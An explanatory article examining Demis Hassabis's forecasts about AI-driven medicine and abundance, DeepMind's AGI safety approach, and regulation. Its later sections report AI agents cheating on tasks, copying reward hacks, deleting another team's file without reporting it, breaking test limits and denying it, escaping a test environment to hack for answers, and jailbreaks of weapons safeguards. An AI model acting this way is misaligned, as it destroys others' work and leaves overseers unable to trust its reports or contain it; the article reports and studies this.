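The science writer Philip Ball discussed the claim in New Scientist in July 2025, and also criticised the interview for moving on after Hassabis made it. The criticism seems fair, since Pelley could have asked which trials Hassabis expected to skip, or whether he was including old age. Ball argued in his book *How Life Works* (2023) that nobody can work out how cells and bodies behave from their molecules alone. If he is right, even a perfect catalogue of protein shapes would leave much of disease unexplained.

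Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argued in 2026 that medicine lacks data more than it lacks intelligence. AlphaFold's history supports this. Experimenters had spent half a century depositing protein structures in one public database, in a standard format, and each entry gave the model a right answer to learn from. Nothing comparable exists for the effects of drugs in human bodies. Companies don't publish many of their failures, and a patient's response depends on age, other illnesses and other medicines. A more capable model can learn more from poor data, but it can't recover measurements that nobody took.

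Hassabis replies that he wants a platform of many models like AlphaFold, each handling a different part of drug design, which together would work for nearly any disease. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that moving the work from laboratories to computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient".

The reply answers one objection, that researchers would have to solve thousands of diseases one at a time. A model that predicts whether a molecule will damage the liver is as useful for a malaria drug as for a cancer drug. The reply is a weaker answer to Javorsky, because each of those models needs its own data, and data on toxicity in people come largely from the trials Hassabis hopes to speed up. If the models became accurate enough for regulators to accept simulated evidence in place of some human testing, the calculation above would change completely, but no system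 is close to that yet.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Isomorphic Labs has not kept to its own timetable. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI-designed drugs would be in trials by the end of that year, and Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company was preparing for its first human trials. At Davos in January 2026, he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development, but it is more awkward for Hassabis because his argument is about speed.

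Investors don't seem to mind. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, which it said would help it move from inventing models to "applying them at scale", and another $5 billion on 17 November. According to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026), these were the two largest cash infusions in biotech of 2026. An earlier round of $600 million brings the total to $7.7 billion. On 19 November, Isomorphic Labs announced a research deal with the drug company MSD, adding to its deals with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson.

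In the November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs reported positive results from preclinical work (the stage before human testing) on cancer and immune diseases. Hassabis said the money would help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that the company published no data, didn't name the drug it would test first and gave no date for a first dose. By early December, less than a month before the revised deadline, the company had not announced a first patient.

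Other companies are well ahead. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on it. The target, TNIK, is an enzyme that helps drive the scarring. The developers' paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months. Such figures need some care. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, critics of an earlier AI-designed molecule objected that its much-quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

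*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that rentosertib's phase IIa trial in China divided 71 patients among three dosing schedules and a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo had lost 20.3 millilitres, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The improvement is striking because drugs for this disease normally only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for an illness that lasts years. Other drugs for the disease have looked good in phase II and then failed.

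*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reported the move to phase III in July 2026, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's dose on 9 September. The company had nominated the molecule in early 2021. The stage that AI shortened took a year and a half, and the drug then took more than five and a half years to reach its first phase III patient.

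The psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along still, though whether it counts as AI-designed is partly a matter of marketing. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, using physics simulations and machine learning, and later sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. Takeda's phase III results cover nearly 3,000 patients, and American regulators should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on a rival pill, according to the trial's lead investigator in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026).

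This is probably the best late-stage result so far for any drug that arguably fits the label. But the drug is a daily pill for a disease that doctors could already treat, and nearly two thirds of the patients still had some psoriasis.

### Radical abundance

Hassabis told Pelley that AI could lead to the end of disease and to "radical abundance", which CBS explained as the elimination of scarcity. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had used the phrase as the title of a 2013 book. Drexler expected abundance to come from atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by guiding molecules into exact positions, letting factories make almost anything cheaply from common materials.

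Hassabis expects AI to bring about radical abundance by solving scientific problems on which many others depend, above all in energy and materials. In his June 2025 interview with WIRED, he gave water shortages as an example. Removing salt from seawater is already possible but takes a lot of energy, so cheap clean power, perhaps from nuclear fusion, would largely solve the problem.

Desalination is a good example, partly because it also shows the limits of the idea. Energy commonly makes up between a third and a half of the cost of desalinated water. Even if power were free, somebody would still have to pay for the plant, the membranes and the pipes, and a town far from the sea would need a lot of pipe. Cheap energy makes most things cheaper, but not free. Some goods, such as land in a city centre, would stay scarce however capable AI became.

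DeepMind has worked on both energy and materials. In 2022 it and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI system to control the superheated gas inside an experimental fusion reactor, one of many problems to solve before anyone can build a fusion power station. In 2023 its materials system, GNoME, predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which it rated about 380,000 the most stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Much as in medicine, computers can now propose candidates far faster than anyone can make them and find uses for them.

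Even if the science works, the goods still have to reach people. Griffin (2025), in *Google DeepMind founder says AI could cure all disease by 2035*, accepts that AI may find the cures but calls access to them "a different matter". Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that the gains would have to be shared fairly, which he described as more of a political question. It is reasonable for a scientist to leave that question to politics, but his forecast of abundance for everyone depends on fair distribution, which he doesn't forecast.

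Hassabis's favourite comparison, the Industrial Revolution, doesn't help his case here, because most workers took roughly two generations to benefit from it. He expects AGI to have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution", and ten times faster, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In Britain in the first decades of the 19th century, output per worker rose while real wages hardly moved, a period that the economic historian Robert Allen calls Engels' pause.

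Tuberculosis is a clear example of a disease that persists despite a cure. Doctors have been able to cure it with drugs since the middle of the 20th century. The standard treatment takes four to six months, costs tens of dollars and works in nearly nine out of ten patients whose infection isn't drug-resistant. Yet the World Health Organization's 2025 report estimated that tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024, more than any other single infectious agent. Of the 10.7 million who fell ill, about 2.4 million were not reported as newly diagnosed. They needed a nearby clinic, a test and a health service that could keep them on the pills for months, which a better model of the bacterium's proteins would not have provided.

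Still, invention can make distribution easier. A one-week cure would be much easier to deliver than one that takes months, and health workers already use software to read chest X-rays where there is no radiologist. Smallpox disappeared partly because scientists learned to freeze-dry the vaccine so it survived heat. Eradication also took vaccinators who went from village to village for more than a decade, and governments that paid them.

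## His concerns about misuse and control

Hassabis told Pelley that people with bad intentions may use AI systems to do harm, which CBS News noted is already happening, and that developers may lose control of systems as these become more autonomous and powerful. He repeated both concerns to Perrigo a week later and again in a June 2025 CNN interview that ABC 17 News carried, where he said they worried him more than the loss of jobs.

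He explained both concerns most fully to Perrigo. Misuse is hard to prevent because a system that helps chemists find cures could help someone else find toxins. He wants to give researchers access while denying it to attackers, from individuals to "rogue nations", and called this "a really hard conundrum". Open models make misuse harder to prevent, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it and train away its refusals. He had raised that problem two months before the broadcast, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

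Hassabis asked how developers could build guardrails that a very capable, self-improving system couldn't move. He wouldn't say how likely a loss of control was, and he took the disagreement among eminent researchers to mean that nobody yet knows enough to quantify the risk.

Hassabis also worried that competition makes both dangers worse. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that the race for AI dominance "could become a race to the bottom for safety", while CBS's article mentions only "a concern" that safety may not be a priority. VentureBeat apparently merged Pelley's question with Hassabis's answer. Pelley asked whether the race for dominance was a race to the bottom for safety, and Hassabis answered that this was one of his big worries, because competition might lead some developers to cut corners. The change matters little, since Hassabis accepted the description, and Stanford Graduate School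 of Business later reported a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories as his own worry.

He offered Pelley two remedies. Leading companies and countries should coordinate, and developers should teach AI systems values.

### DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Earlier that month, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, had set out how Google DeepMind meant to prevent harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. They sort the risks by who, if anyone, means harm:

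- **Misuse:** a user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that it didn't know needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations and AI systems together produce a harm that no single one of them caused.

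"Knowingly" here covers any case where the reason for the harm lies in the model or its training, so a model that flatters users because raters rewarded flattery counts as misaligned.

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment because both involve an adversary, either a person or the AI system itself, who will look for gaps in the defences. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary engineering, such as testing a system and releasing it in stages, works well against them. Structural risks often need new laws or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone.

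This matches the two dangers Hassabis named on television, but leaves out the race between companies that he said made them worse. Shah and colleagues mention this structural risk, "a potential race to the bottom on safety", but leave it to governance, which they call at least as important as the technical work. They also explain that one careful company can't solve misuse alone, because an attacker who finds its model well guarded can switch to a competitor's.

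Reducing one of these dangers can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for making AI systems do what people want probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system is also a better tool for someone with bad aims. They think a method could in principle avoid this. One reason to want more from AI than obedience is that a system with values of its own might refuse to help such a person.

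### Teaching values to an AI system

Hassabis believes developers can teach AI systems morality. "They learn by demonstration. They learn by teaching," he told Pelley, and said developers should give them values and guardrails "much in the way that you would teach a child".

The demonstrations are examples of good answers that developers use in the later stage of training, and these examples include refusals of harmful requests. For feedback, raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model further to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers can also write down principles, such as the 23 rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's experimental chatbot from 2022. After training, people could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule about 8% of the time. Anthropic has its models criticise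 and revise their own answers using a written list of principles.

The comparison with a child is reasonable in that examples and correction can convey things that are hard to write as rules. But it breaks down because most children care what their parents think and can often tell when they have hurt someone. Feedback training gives the model a score and reinforces whatever raises it, including behaviour the developers never wanted. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming. In one of their examples, developers reward an AI trader for making money and penalise it when they catch it insider trading, which in effect rewards insider trading that nobody notices. Children learn the same lesson from parents who punish only what they see, so the comparison does apply here, though not in a way that helps Hassabis's case.

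Goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot, because training appears to go well. Suppose developers reward a coding system whenever they put its code into use. During training, good code is mostly what gets accepted, so the rewards can't show whether the system has learned to write good code or to get its code accepted. If it has learned to get its code accepted, and its developers later give it more permissions and less supervision, it might plant a flaw that lets it bypass review. Shah and colleagues considered specification gaming very common, but were much less sure that goal misgeneralisation would produce harmful long-term goals, which they had not yet observed.

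Their plan therefore has a second line of defence in case the teaching fails. They would treat the model as a company treats an employee it doesn't trust, by restricting its access, logging its actions and having other AI systems monitor it. These measures are consistent with Hassabis's guardrails, but they bear little resemblance to bringing up a child.

Models also copy bad demonstrations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", whereas a child who sees a sibling caught usually becomes more careful. The agents met these examples while working, without any retraining, so the experiments are better evidence about imitation during a task than about how training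 instils values. Still, they suggest that showing a model what not to do may not be enough.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests checks whether models do what people intend by measuring how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

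Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's other models cheated more. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

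The scenarios test for cheating, so the figure for Flash doesn't mean that it cheats on most of the work people give it. The comparison between companies is more informative, because every model was tested on the same scenarios. Hassabis had handed over the laboratory by the time Google released the Gemini 4 models, though he ran it for much of the time his staff would have been developing them.

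A low score on one test is also less reassuring than it looks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking exercises with set limits. All five broke the limits in some of their 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of them, and most would not admit it afterwards. Shah and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could behave well whenever it is being evaluated.

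Deleting a file is a small matter, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that a model that cheats on small tasks will be less safe when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to do worse things. It also says that in July OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

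The misuse figures need a similar adjustment, because a determined attacker won't stop at one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would break Neon's chemical safeguards about 69% of the time and Astra's about 25%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who breaks a safeguard still has much more to do to produce a working weapon, but the difference would matter to someone choosing between the models.

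### The Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report

When the interview aired, Google was itself facing a complaint that it had cut corners. It had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free to users of its assistant within a week, without publishing a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

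Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, four days before the broadcast. It didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, saw the thin documentation as a sign of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Google published more at the end of the month. In its later reports, the company said that the model had crossed none of its danger thresholds, but had come close enough to one, for help with cyberattacks, to set off an early warning.

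On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, released by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Companies there had promised to be open about how they assess risks and whether outsiders take part. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping those commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and others.

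The reply mostly doesn't address the complaint, which was that Google had told the public too little and too late. Google has a technical defence, since the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing test results. But calling the product "experimental" is a poor excuse when anyone could use it for free. Google also released new versions of the model in May and June, and a report on one version doesn't automatically cover the next. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the leading developers' safety tests, notes whether the final tests used the version released to the public.

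### From international standards to "wrong" regulation

In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that he wanted international standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. He didn't say who would write or enforce the standards. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, he asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reported that he wanted more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years. He expected AGI in about 2030, so the rules could easily come after it.

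By July, Hassabis was pressing for faster action. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test the most capable models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. At first, laboratories would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to have it operating by the end of the year.

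The idea was popular in the industry. Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised it, and Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) contrasted him with rivals whose reputations get in the way of their message. The companies also had a practical reason to like it. In June the American government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Amodei wanted a stricter system, in which an agency like the one that regulates aviation would have the power to block unsafe models.

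Hassabis's proposal is far more concrete than anything he said in 2025, but it has gaps. A laboratory could ignore the new body until membership became compulsory, whereas American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. The industry would probably provide most of the money, and the laboratories would help design the first tests, although Axios reports that he wants most board members to be independent. A foreign developer could still put its model's weights online for anyone to download. A review before release would also come too late to prevent an accident inside a laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

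In October he sounded much less enthusiastic about regulation. According to 澎湃新闻, he told the Wall Street Journal that rushing to legislate before people understand the technology will almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. 程 presents the remark as Hassabis's response to the bills that governments around the world were hurrying to write.

The two positions are compatible if Hassabis objects to fixed rules and wants adjustable ones. A legislature may not revisit a law for years, while the standards body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and make them compulsory only after they had worked.

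But in July he wrote that progress was outpacing understanding, and gave this as a reason for urgent action. In October he gave the same lack of understanding as a reason to hold back on regulation. Shah and colleagues handle this better in a paper from his own laboratory. They agree that premature regulation often backfires, and cite the benefits of deregulating American airlines. For most risks they would release a technology in stages, watch for harm and then respond. They reject that approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity, because by the time anyone observes one it is too late. Holding back is therefore sensible for ordinary harms, but not for the two dangers Hassabis says he worries about most. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner governments regulate AI, the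 better.

### Warning of a race while running in it

Hassabis has helped speed up the race he warns about. Google's progress with Gemini led Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025. Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind is the "engine room" of Google's products and that Google must be willing to disrupt itself before others do.

He has also defended dropping a ban on military use that he once insisted on. When Google bought DeepMind, he got it to pledge never to use the lab's technology for military purposes. Google now sells services that contain DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Perrigo asked whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that open models had already made much of the technology available to everyone. Those may be good reasons,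 but a company in a race can nearly always claim that its rivals are dangerous and that the technology is spreading anyway.

In Hassabis's defence, leaving the race would probably not stop it. Shah and colleagues point out that restraint by some developers may achieve little if an incautious one carries on. Google would also have less influence over any common standard if it dropped out. Hassabis has been fairly consistent, too. He told Perrigo in 2022 that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", and the slowdown he proposed in 2026 would have applied to his own laboratory. Hunt (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* that, to Hassabis, winning means helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely.

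This is a decent defence of staying in the race, though every other laboratory can use it too. It doesn't excuse neglecting easy precautions. Google could have published a proper safety report alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro without falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic face the same competitive pressure and have released models that cheat less than Google's.
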